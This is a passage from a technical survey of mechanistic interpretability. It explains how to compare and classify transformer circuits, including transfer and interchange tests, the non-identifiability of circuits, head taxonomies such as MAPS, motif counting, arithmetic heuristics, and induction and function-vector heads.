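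Matching heads by their behaviour solves this but raises the similarity expected by chance. The matching procedure picks the most similar partner for each head, so even unrelated circuits will look somewhat alike. A fair baseline has to use the same procedure.

### Transfer from one task to another

A transfer test shows whether the parts of one circuit are enough for another task. Faithfulness varies from one sample of prompts to the next, so the researcher needs to know how large a shortfall is too large to be noise. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compares two variants of a task, i and j, using

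shortfall = faithfulness of circuit j on variant j − faithfulness of circuit i on variant j

A transfer counts as a failure only if the shortfall exceeds a noise floor, estimated by repeatedly resampling the test prompts. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one direction and 7 in neither.

The common one-way result is ambiguous, because one mechanism might include the other or the two might only partly overlap. A circuit's faithfulness can drop sharply between questions from the same task. In one task, the prompt lists objects in boxes and asks what a certain box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

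Two-way transfer can also mislead, because one circuit can contain two mechanisms. The same paper extracted a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B from an equal mixture of addition and box questions. That circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Yet the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Large circuits can more easily contain two mechanisms, so a comparison should use circuits of similar size.

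A researcher can transfer only a description of the roles a circuit's components play from one model to another, not a list of its connections. To test whether the second model has the same circuit, the researcher finds the components that play those roles in it, ablates everything else, and measures faithfulness again.

### Interchange and agreement on the algorithm

An interchange test replaces an activation inside the circuit with the same activation from another input. Suppose an activation in GPT-2 small represents which name is repeated. If a researcher takes its value from a sentence that repeats "Mary" and inserts it into the sentence that repeats "John", the model's answer should change from "Mary" to "John". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that change the output as predicted.

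A researcher can compare two tasks or two kinds of input within one model by swapping activations between them. If an activation from one works in place of the corresponding activation in the other, both use the same representation at that point. A circuit that combines two mechanisms could pass a transfer test and still fail this test. A successful swap at the last position near the end of the model shows little about how the model found the answer, because the residual stream there already contains it.

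A researcher can't move activations directly between two models, because their residual streams use unrelated coordinates, but can test both models against the same algorithm. An algorithm for the Mary-and-John task might have one variable for the repeated name and another for the remaining name. The researcher looks for activations in each model that correspond to these variables, then checks that swapping them has the effect the algorithm predicts. If both models pass, they match on that algorithm. The researcher should also test rival algorithms, because a network can pass with more than one.

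### One copying task, 75 circuits

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) applied most of these tests to a single task. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target word. The task requires only copying, so the meaning of the words should not matter.

The researchers varied how common the words were by making four frequency bands of 703 words each, matched for word length, plus a control condition that drew from all four in proportion to their frequency in the training data. They generated three independent sets of prompts for each condition and ran ACDC, the algorithm that deletes connections one at a time, on each set. Repeating this for five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave 75 circuits. They chose each model's pruning threshold on the control condition,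 so it could not favour any band.

The circuits passed the usual checks. Ablating a circuit reduced accuracy to almost zero, and every circuit did better than 100 random ones of the same size.

The circuits showed some signs of specialising by word frequency, but their overlap was weak evidence for it. Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands in all five models, but only by 0.013 to 0.032 on the Jaccard index, which is roughly how much the index varied between repeated extractions. Circuits from different bands also overlapped far more than chance. In Pythia-1.4b their average index was 0.37, against about 0.014 for random circuits of that size. The other signs were that circuits for rare words were bigger in the four larger models, and that in Pythia-1.4b they reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while circuits for common words reached 71.7%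 on rare words.

To find out what the differing connections do, the researchers started with the common core, the connections present in all five conditions. They added the connections specific to one band and measured the gain in accuracy on every condition. Transfer efficiency is

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other four conditions / gain on the band's own condition

A value of 1 means the added connections help every condition equally, while a value near 0 would mean they help only their own band.

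| Model | Model's connections in the circuit | Circuit's connections in all five conditions | Circuit accuracy kept by the common core | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 30.9% | 73.7% | 71% | 81% |
| Pythia-160m | 12.3% | 50.7% | 67% | 93% |
| Pythia-410m | 4.4% | 36.4% | 53% | 96% |
| Pythia-1b | 9.1% | 38.9% | 45% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2.8% | 27.2% | 14% | 97% |

The supposedly specialised connections helped the other bands almost as much as their own. The advantage for their own band was small, between 0.016 and 0.029 in accuracy, and it shrank to below 0.012 when the ablation used zeros instead of activations from corrupted prompts.

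An apparent inconsistency makes the transfer figures harder to interpret. In all five models, the gain from the band-specific connections equals, to two decimal places, the whole gap between the common core and the full circuit. Yet according to the paper, connections found in only one condition add almost nothing. Perhaps the calculation included every connection outside the common core. If so, some of the high transfer efficiency is unsurprising, since connections shared by two, three or four conditions should help more than one band.

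Independently of this calculation, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's accuracy in the models with 160 million or more parameters. In Pythia-1.4b, the common core of connections found in all five conditions recovered only 14%, so requiring a connection to appear in every condition can discard most of a working circuit.

Repeating the extraction on the same band gave equally varied circuits. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three extractions, compared with 68–73% in Pythia-70m. The circuits still did about as well on prompts from another extraction as on the prompts used to extract them, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. A difference between circuits is not evidence of two mechanisms if it also appears between two runs on the same kind of input.

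Source-level evaluation, a common way of evaluating circuits, hides much of this variation. It keeps all the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit, whereas edge-level evaluation keeps only the connections that the algorithm selected. In Pythia-1.4b, the common core's accuracy was 0.85 higher with source-level evaluation, because information could flow through connections outside the circuit. An incomplete circuit can therefore look almost perfect, and two different circuits can look equally good because of connections that aren't part of them.

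The researchers also swapped residual streams between bands at the position where the model predicts the target. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activation at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within a band, to within 0.004. This is only modest evidence for a shared mechanism, because the reported figures come from late layers, where the stream may already contain the target.

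The one real effect of word frequency was that the model reached its final prediction later for rare words (after 78–90% of its layers) than for common words (after 61–72%). So the same circuit can take longer on some inputs, and a difference in timing does not necessarily mean that the mechanism is different.

To check the extraction method, the researchers repeated the comparison with EAP-IG. The resulting circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.28 to 0.60 with the ACDC circuits, but they also showed little specialisation by band. At the same size as the ACDC circuits, most of the EAP-IG circuits were too inaccurate for this to be strong evidence. Larger EAP-IG circuits, which worked better, also showed little specialisation.

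This evidence comes from one artificial task, one way of varying the input, and one family of fairly small models. The researchers also lacked a positive control, a case where the mechanisms differ and the tests detect it. They tried a reversed version of the copying task, but the model got none of it right. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, seven pairs failed to transfer in either direction, which suggests that transfer tests can find differences, although that paper used another version of the test. The copying results don't show that structural differences never matter.

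### Why one behaviour can have many circuits

The simplest cause is redundancy. If two routes carry the same information, an algorithm looking for a small circuit can delete either one but must then keep the other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests that small differences in the input determine which one it keeps. Chen and colleagues add a mathematical argument. Near a given input, the output is roughly a sum of contributions from many connections. A large model has so many subsets of connections that some with little in common will have nearly the same sum. If the right answer scores clearly higher than the alternatives, the small differences between these sums do not change the model's answer.

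Removing one connection at a time can hide redundancy. When Chen and colleagues removed any one of their three most effective connections from the full model, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or more, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

The model can also adjust to the ablation, as GPT-2 small does with its backup heads. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family, using factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's importance both by how much its output directly raised the logit of the model's top answer and by how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

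For most layers and prompts, the second number was smaller than the first. We would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer also disrupts any later layers that depend on it. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 caused those in layer 20 to contribute more. Some later MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches units off and would have been an obvious explanation for the backups.

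Self-repair can hide what an ablated component normally does, and it can also bring components into a circuit that matter only after the ablation. Chen and colleagues argue that their alternative circuits are not such backups, because they are already active in normal operation. Running a circuit with the rest of the model switched off does not quite establish this, since the circuit may behave differently in the intact model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* is more cautious, saying its results show only that several extracted circuits can perform the same function, not that the model itself has several independent pathways.

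The accepted tests may not determine a unique answer, even when researchers can check every possibility. This problem is called non-identifiability, a term from statistics for cases where more than one set of parameters fits the data equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated it in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which is small enough to search exhaustively. They trained it to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

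The search found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, the researchers listed every consistent way to interpret its neurons as logic gates, and found 536 on average. They also started from algorithms and tested whether the network implemented them. XOR can be computed with many formulas, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". They tried two algorithms, and both passed the interchange test perfectly. In total, they found 159 ways to place these algorithms in the network.

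Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpreted circuits from 38 to 910,000. Many of these are presumably close variants of one another, so the figure exaggerates how much they disagree. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. This may be a hopeful sign for language models, which learn many tasks. Still, in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

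In large models, measurement noise adds to these difficulties. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that the effect of ablating a component varies a lot from one input to another, even when measured exactly. Fast approximations add more error, which helps explain why extracted circuits are so sensitive to prompts and settings. They recommend treating a circuit as a statistical estimate and routinely reporting how stable it is.

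### A procedure for comparing two circuits

These findings suggest a workable procedure:

1. Decide whether the claim is about the same components, the same roles or the same operation. Use one extraction method, one unit, one metric and one kind of ablation for both circuits, and keep their sizes similar.

2. Extract each circuit at least three times from fresh samples of prompts, and keep the connections that appear in most runs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends five or more extractions for models with at least a billion parameters. The overlap between repeated runs shows how much variation is just noise.

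3. Within one model, compare the overlap between the two circuits with chance and with the overlap between repeated runs. Between models, match the components first and put the baseline through the same matching. In either case, treat the overlap as a description and not yet as a verdict.

4. Run each circuit on the other's task with edge-level evaluation, and compare any shortfall with the noise floor. Between models, transfer the roles instead. Include a pair of circuits that are known to differ, to confirm that the test can detect a difference.

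5. If transfer works in both directions, swap activations at intermediate steps and not only near the output. Then test the proposed algorithm against plausible rivals.

If the circuits transfer both ways and the intermediate swaps work, they can reasonably be called the same at the level of the operation, even if they share few connections. To claim that they have the same roles, one must also show that their components match and are wired in the same way. The circuits are probably different if neither transfers, the shortfalls exceed the noise, and repeated extractions of each circuit do transfer to one another. One-way transfer is best reported as partial overlap. If a circuit fails even on fresh prompts for its own task, the extraction needs fixing before any comparison.

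## Sorting circuits into functional types

The full procedure for comparing two circuits is too slow for sorting a large collection. A hundred circuits make 4,950 pairs, and each pair would need repeated extractions, transfer tests and swaps. Researchers therefore sort by measures that are faster to compute, such as how a head scores on a standard test, what its weights do, or which connections matter on each prompt. The groups depend on the measure used, so it is at first only a guess that the members of a group share a mechanism.

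### Scoring heads on role tests

The simplest approach is to define some roles in advance and score every head on each of them. The previous-token score is the average share of attention a head puts on the token just before the current one. To compute the induction score, the researcher gives the model a random sequence twice in a row and measures how much the head attends from each token in the second copy to the token that followed its first occurrence. A copying score is based on the head's output and is the share of tokens that the head strongly promotes after reading them.

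Here is an invented example with five heads:

| Head | Previous-token | Induction | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

If each head gets the role on which it scores highest, A is a previous-token head, C is an induction head, and B, D and E are copying heads. We could also treat each row as a point and keep merging the closest points until three groups remain. That puts A with B and C with D, and leaves E alone.

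Classifying circuits by their highest score hides that B does nearly as well on the previous-token test as on copying. If we group them by distance, the result depends on how we scale the tests. For example, B would join E instead of A if the copying score counted double.

Real heads are often at least as mixed as B. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B by the operation it served, excluding attention sinks. For the median head, the most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of its attention. A single label would describe such a head poorly, although a small share of attention can have a large effect on the output.

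Scores also change with the prompts. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted heads into three roles, called splitting, transmission and fact retrieval, on prompts like "A is True, B is False, (¬A or ¬B) is". All three roles appeared in Qwen3, Llama and Mistral models. In Qwen3-8B, the roles remained when the researchers changed the order of the prompt, but the number of splitting heads rose from 66 to 116, so it is less certain which heads fill which roles.

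Role tests can only find roles that somebody has already thought of, and they sort individual heads. To sort circuits, a researcher must also record how the labelled heads connect.

### Reading an operation from the weights

A head can behave differently on different inputs, so any set of prompts may miss some of what it does. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, avoid prompts altogether. Their method, MAPS, computes a table for each head from its weights:

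M = E · W · U

E turns each token into a vector, W is the part of the head that determines what it writes, and U turns vectors into logits. The entry in row s and column t of the product EWU measures how strongly the head promotes token t when it attends to token s. In a copying head, the large entries lie on the diagonal.

To test for an operation such as "country to capital", they take a list of pairs (France and Paris, Egypt and Cairo) and compute

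score = share of pairs (s, t) for which t is among the k highest entries in row s

For most operations k is 10, or 25 in the Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary. A head counts as implementing the operation if it scores at least 15%, a threshold chosen partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads. This threshold is lenient, because a head that promotes the right capital for one country in six would qualify. The same calculation with the signs reversed finds heads that suppress the answer.

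Elhelo and Geva applied this to 20 operations in six models, from GPT-2 xl to Llama-3.1 70B, and checked the labels by ablation. In Pythia 12B, removing the country-to-capital heads reduced accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0% without reducing accuracy on control tasks. Removing the same number of random heads left accuracy on capitals at 95%. Other labels were less specific. Removing the heads that turn adjectives into comparatives reduced accuracy on that task from 91% to 20%, but also on control tasks from 92% to 63%.

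MAPS recovered the name-copying heads that earlier researchers had found in GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. It also found 25 more heads in GPT-2 Small and 46 more in GPT-2 Medium that perform similar operations. These extra heads may belong to circuits nobody has traced yet.

The method can also start without a list of operations. It picks the tokens that a head amplifies most, looks up what the head maps them to, and uses GPT-4o to describe any pattern. GPT-4o found a pattern in 62% of the 2,224 heads of GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, such as mapping "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". In a study with human judges, GPT-4o was right 80% of the time about whether a pattern existed.

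MAPS classifies a head only by what it writes, not by where it attends. An induction head and a name-mover head could therefore both be labeled as copying heads, although they select what to copy in different ways. MAPS can also detect only operations that can be expressed as pairs of single tokens, which excludes any based on position. It labels fewer heads in the early layers, where the model may not yet represent information in terms of output tokens.

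### Clustering the circuits of single prompts

Studying the circuits behind individual prompts can reveal types that nobody defined in advance. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) identifies such types for the Mary-and-John task, using a tracing method called ACC++.

ACC++ explains why a head attends where it does, which attribution graphs leave out. It splits the matrix that sets a head's attention scores into separate channels, its singular vectors. Within each channel, it finds the contributions from earlier components whose removal would push the attention below a threshold. Each of these contributions, called signals, becomes an edge, and the method then repeats the search at the upstream components. It needs only one forward pass and no corrupted prompt, but it does not trace what caused an MLP block to send a signal.

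Each circuit is then a set of pairs, each made up of an edge and its channel. Franco and colleagues computed the Jaccard distance (one minus the Jaccard index) between every two circuits and applied average-linkage clustering. This method starts with each circuit in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members. The researcher sets the number of groups by choosing when to stop merging.

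In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups, depending on whether the right answer is the first name in the prompt ("Mary and John ... John gave") or the second ("Jack and Kelly ... Jack gave"). Pythia-160M had a larger number of smaller groups, which followed the wording of the prompts. So a list of subtypes based on GPT-2 small would not have fitted Pythia-160M.

In both GPT-2 groups, the same head in layer 9 moves the right name to the output, but the signals suggest that it finds the name in different ways. When the right name comes second, four other heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and the layer-9 head uses that mark. When the right name comes first, the layer-9 head relies on more general cues about repeated structure.

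Whether these are one type or two depends on the level of description. They share an operation and at least one important role, but that role receives different inputs, so a taxonomy could reasonably list them as two variants of one type. The same question arises in mGPT, a multilingual model, where the circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts used many of the same components but partly different signals. These circuits clustered first by template and second by language.

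A language model generated the descriptions of the signals, and they are only suggestive. By the paper's statistical test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, compared with 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

Clusters can also reflect differences that do not matter to the computation, as with the 75 copying circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The reversed copying task in that paper did not work as a positive control, but another task did. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six models, ablations confirmed that the two rules used different groups of components, and the usual comparison detected the difference in both structure and function. Clusters of circuits therefore need the same functional tests before anyone calls them mechanisms.

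### Grouping examples before extraction

Most extraction methods average scores over a whole set of prompts, so the prompts have to be grouped before averaging. Otherwise one circuit can combine two mechanisms, as with the mixture of addition and box questions in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. Of the connections in that mixed circuit, 28% also appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 2% in neither.

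To address this, the paper sorts the examples before extracting circuits. For each example, it scores every connection and keeps the smallest set that accounts for 99% of the total score. It then compresses each set to 20 numbers, groups the examples with k-means clustering (which assigns each one to the nearest of k centres), and extracts one circuit per group.

Circuits found by splitting any dataset will differ somewhat by chance, so the researchers also divided the examples at random into the same number of groups as a control. On a mixture of the Mary-and-John task and sequence completion in GPT-2 small, their method formed seven groups, none of which mixed the two tasks. Each group's circuit was faithful on its own task, and its faithfulness on the other was mostly close to zero. The random groups mixed both tasks, and their circuits worked on both.

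The evidence is weaker within a single task. The method separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred to the other. In four of these pairs, the new circuits also split clearly, each working on a different variant, while the random control showed a boundary in two. For the 129 pairs with one-way or two-way transfer, the method did not consistently find more structure than random splitting.

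Arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B illustrates the one-way case. The method separated additions of two numbers from additions of three. The circuit from the three-number group worked on both kinds of problem, while the circuit from the two-number group worked only on two-number problems. Adding three numbers may use the mechanism for adding two, plus something more. If so, giving the groups unrelated labels would hide the connection between them.

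Choosing the number of groups is also difficult. Within tasks, the automatic criterion produced too many groups, so the researchers used the known number of variants instead. Somebody exploring an unfamiliar task would not know that number.

### Counting wiring patterns

Motif counting uses only the shape of the wiring, unlike the grouping methods above, which depend on particular components or on someone's list of roles. Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues introduced it in *Network Motifs* (2002), where they defined a motif as a pattern of connections that occurs significantly more often in a network than in randomised versions of it. There are 13 ways to connect three nodes with directed edges. One is the feedforward loop, in which X feeds Y and Z, and Y also feeds Z.

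The randomised networks are the null model: they show how often the pattern would appear if nothing special favoured it. Milo and colleagues kept each node's number of incoming and outgoing edges but shuffled which nodes they connect. The result is a Z-score:

Z = (count in the real network − average count in the randomised networks) / standard deviation of the randomised counts

The network of genes that regulate each other in the bacterium *E. coli* contains 40 feedforward loops, compared with 7 ± 3 in randomised networks, a Z-score of about 10. The list of Z-scores for all the patterns in a network serves as its fingerprint. In electronic chips, these fingerprints distinguished forward-logic circuits from digital multipliers, which suggests that they could help sort circuits by function.

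To apply this to an attribution graph, researchers need a suitable null model. Influence in a transformer runs only from earlier layers to later ones, so the graph cannot contain a closed loop. If the randomised graphs could contain loops, their absence from the real graph would look like a discovery. *Testing biological network motif significance with exponential random graph models* (2020) describes a similar case in gene networks, where other features of the network were enough to explain why a three-node cycle seemed to be avoided. The null model for a transformer should at least preserve the order of the layers.

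The counts also depend on how a researcher draws the graph, because merging several features into one supernode removes some patterns and creates others. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates this merging with a language model, which makes it practical to merge features the same way across many graphs. But the method ignores each feature's layer and position, and the paper tests it on only 15 reference graphs from one model.

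A more basic problem is that wiring does not determine function. Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006) showed in *Network motifs* that the bi-fan, in which two nodes each feed the same two others, can behave in many ways. *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits* simulated nearly 17 million three-gene circuits and found that each of the 104 possible wirings could perform at least 12 functions, and 93 of them could perform more than a hundred.

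Transformers probably have the same problem. Feedforward loops can easily arise in circuits that copy, recall or add because of the residual stream. Motif counts may be more useful for spotting unusual graphs. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) similarly trains a classifier on structural features of attribution graphs to predict whether a reasoning step is correct.

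### Existing classifications cover heads

*Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, a survey by Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), gives the most detailed published classification. It sorts several dozen kinds of attention head into four stages modelled on human problem-solving: recalling knowledge, identifying what is in the context, reasoning, and preparing the answer. It also lists the model families in which researchers found each kind.

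The survey classifies only attention heads, not MLP blocks. It also places heads from the same circuit in different stages. Previous-token heads and induction heads work together in one circuit, but the survey assigns the first to the context stage and the second to the reasoning stage. Some of its categories describe a result instead of an operation. For example, a "truthfulness head" is defined by activity that correlates with truthful answers, not by what the head computes.

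*Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) is a later classification with eight cognitive functions, which it applies across several model families. It too sorts heads.

No one appears to have published a catalogue of whole circuits across models. The closest thing is the set of mappings that Elhelo and Geva released with MAPS, which covers only attention heads. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) provides a standard file format for circuits that extraction, evaluation and editing tools can all use. A catalogue would need such a format, but the CircuitKIT library does not collect known circuits.

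### Heads with several roles, tasks with several mechanisms

Many heads fit into more than one category. MAPS uses four categories of operations: algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation. Among the heads it could label, 38% in GPT-2 xl, 20% in the two Pythia models and 11% in the two Llama models had operations from more than one category. Elhelo and Geva found additional functions in every previously known head they examined.

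However, a head that serves many tasks may perform only one operation, such as fetching a related word. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) studied 50 linguistic phenomena in four translation models and found heads that helped with several of the phenomena. A taxonomy based on tasks would list such a head many times, while one based on operations might list it once.

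Arithmetic poses the opposite difficulty, because a single task involves many mechanisms. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines prompts like "226 − 68 =" in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. At the level of components, the circuit looks simple. A few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the later MLP blocks produce the answer. In Llama3-8B, this circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96.

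Nikankin and colleagues found that the MLP blocks use many simple heuristics rather than a single algorithm, which they call a bag of heuristics. About 200 neurons per layer did most of the computation, and each responded to a simple pattern. One neuron was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of the answers in that range. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. Each neuron raises the right answer's logit slightly, and their combined effect is usually enough for the model to answer correctly.

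The researchers sorted the neurons by comparing the prompts that activated each one with the prompts that a given heuristic should cover. A neuron was labelled with every heuristic for which this overlap exceeded 0.6. This procedure labelled 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator. Ablating all the neurons of one heuristic lowered accuracy on the prompts it covers by 29 points on average, from 95%, and had less effect on other prompts. Accuracy did not fall further partly because other heuristics still supported the answer. The researchers devised the heuristic types after looking at activation patterns, and they acknowledge that the model's own divisions might differ.

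Clustering prompts into separate groups would work poorly here, because each prompt uses several heuristics and shares each heuristic with a different set of other prompts. No such grouping would match the mechanism, so the types must be allowed to overlap.

A tree therefore fits components poorly, because it gives every item exactly one parent. In the invented example above, a threshold of 0.5 would give heads B, C and D two labels each, which describes them better than either grouping did. A shallow tree still makes sense for operations, since copying a name is a kind of copying.

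It also helps to distinguish "is a kind of" from "is a part of". A circuit for adding three numbers may contain the mechanism for adding two without being a kind of that mechanism, and one previous-token head can be part of several circuits. A workable taxonomy would arrange operations in a small tree, allow several labels for each component, and record separately which circuits contain which others.

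### What an entry needs to record

A useful entry would have six fields. The arithmetic circuit shows how they might look:

| Field | What it records | Arithmetic, from Nikankin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | What goes in and what comes out, without naming any component | Two numbers and an operator go in; the result comes out |
| Roles and wiring | What each part does and what it feeds, with the unit of description | Heads move the numbers and operator to the last position; MLP neurons there promote answers that fit simple patterns |
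| Causal tests passed | The tests, with the extraction method, metric and kind of ablation | Faithfulness of 0.96 with mean ablation in Llama3-8B; ablating a heuristic does more damage on the prompts it covers |
| Models where found | Exact models and, where relevant, training checkpoints | Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J |
| Known variants | Differences that leave the operation the same | Partly different neurons for each operator, with about 45% unique to one |
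| Failed replications | Models or prompts where a proper test did not find the circuit | None among the four models |

The field for failed replications is the most likely to stay empty, and an empty field could mean either that every attempt succeeded or that nobody tried. The entry should therefore also list untested cases. For arithmetic, these include models that read numbers one digit at a time. The four models that Nikankin and colleagues studied all read several digits as a single token, and the paper notes that models that read single digits might work differently.

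## Circuits that copy from the context

Text often repeats names, phrases and whole sentences, so a language model can predict many tokens by copying them from earlier in its context. Researchers understand the circuits that do this better than any other kind. These circuits differ mainly in how they select what to copy. Some related attention heads instead make a token less likely because it has already appeared.

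### The induction circuit

Suppose a novel contains the words "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. If we treat "Dursley" as a single token, an induction circuit predicts it in two steps:

1. At the first "Dursley", a previous-token head attends one position back and writes information about "Mrs" into the residual stream.
2. At the second "Mrs", an induction head in a later layer attends to positions that carry information about a preceding "Mrs". This leads it to "Dursley", and it raises the logit of that token.

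The same steps work for almost any tokens A and B, so after "A B ... A" the circuit predicts B. It normally needs two layers because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output from an earlier layer.

The weights show how the two heads fit together. Each head has a query-key matrix, W_QK, which determines where it attends, and an output-value matrix, W_OV, which determines what it writes. If xᵢ is the residual-stream vector at position i, written as a row, the attention score from position i to an earlier position j is

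score(i, j) = xᵢ · W_QK · xⱼᵀ

The model converts these scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. The head then writes xⱼ · W_OV from each position j, multiplied by that position's share.

Let P be the output-value matrix of the previous-token head. This head adds xⱼ₋₁ · P to position j, so the induction head's score gains the term

xᵢ · W_QK · (xⱼ₋₁ · P)ᵀ = xᵢ · (W_QK · Pᵀ) · xⱼ₋₁ᵀ

This term compares the current token with the token before position j. If W_QK · Pᵀ acts roughly like an identity matrix on token vectors, the term is largest when the two tokens are the same. Researchers call this K-composition, because the earlier head changes the key, the vector that other positions match against.

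Copying can be detected from a head's output-value matrix, W_OV. Elhelo and Geva label heads using the table E · W_OV · U, in which copying heads have large diagonal entries. The table's eigenvalues give a quick summary. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to some mixture of tokens raises the logits of that same mixture. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, so if they are mostly positive, the head promotes the tokens it attends to on average, though perhaps not every one.

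*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports that all the induction heads in its small attention-only models had both properties. It also reports evidence of a different circuit in GPT-2. In that circuit, an earlier head at the second "Mrs" attends to the first "Mrs" and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. This works only in models that add position information to the residual stream.

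### The evidence by model size

Weights are hard to interpret in models with MLP blocks, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by behaviour. An induction head must do well on the induction test with repeated random tokens, where memorised phrases don't help, and raise the logit of the token it attends to.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 transformers and measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training, this difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss), just as induction heads formed. One-layer models formed no induction heads and showed no abrupt rise. Individual predictions changed as expected if the models had begun to copy what followed a token earlier in the text. The models became better at completing "The Dursleys" after earlier mentions, but worse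 at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

To test for causation, the researchers altered the architecture so that each head could blend the previous token's key into the current one, which removes the need for a separate previous-token head. One-layer models then showed the improvement too, and deeper models showed it earlier. In small attention-only models, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues grade their own evidence as follows:

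| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP blocks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They had no ablations for the large models. Other mechanisms that combine heads across layers could have formed at the same time and produced much of the effect.

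Part of the evidence about large models comes from heads that pass the induction test but also match text that is similar rather than identical. One head in a 13-billion-parameter model was tested on lines such as "April lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number encodes whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category. Another such head matched words across languages.

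More recent models still have induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 of them in ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter models, but only four in versions with a dedicated copying head. Those versions also copied better. The number of induction heads therefore depends on what else in the architecture can copy.

### Which heads carry few-shot learning

"In-context learning" more often means few-shot learning, where the prompt gives a few examples of a task, such as words with their opposites, and the model applies the pattern to a new word. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with a rival explanation, function-vector heads, which write a vector that represents the task itself, such as "give the opposite". It covers 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion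 parameters.

To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over normal prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output with its average. A head's score is how much this raises the probability of the right answer.

Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the scores were correlated. Function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so ablating one group could also damage the other mechanism. The researchers therefore ablated induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa.

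In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads in this way hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still hurt it badly. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two groups mattered about equally. But on the measure used by Olsson and colleagues, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models got larger. Much of the disagreement therefore arose because researchers used one name for two abilities.

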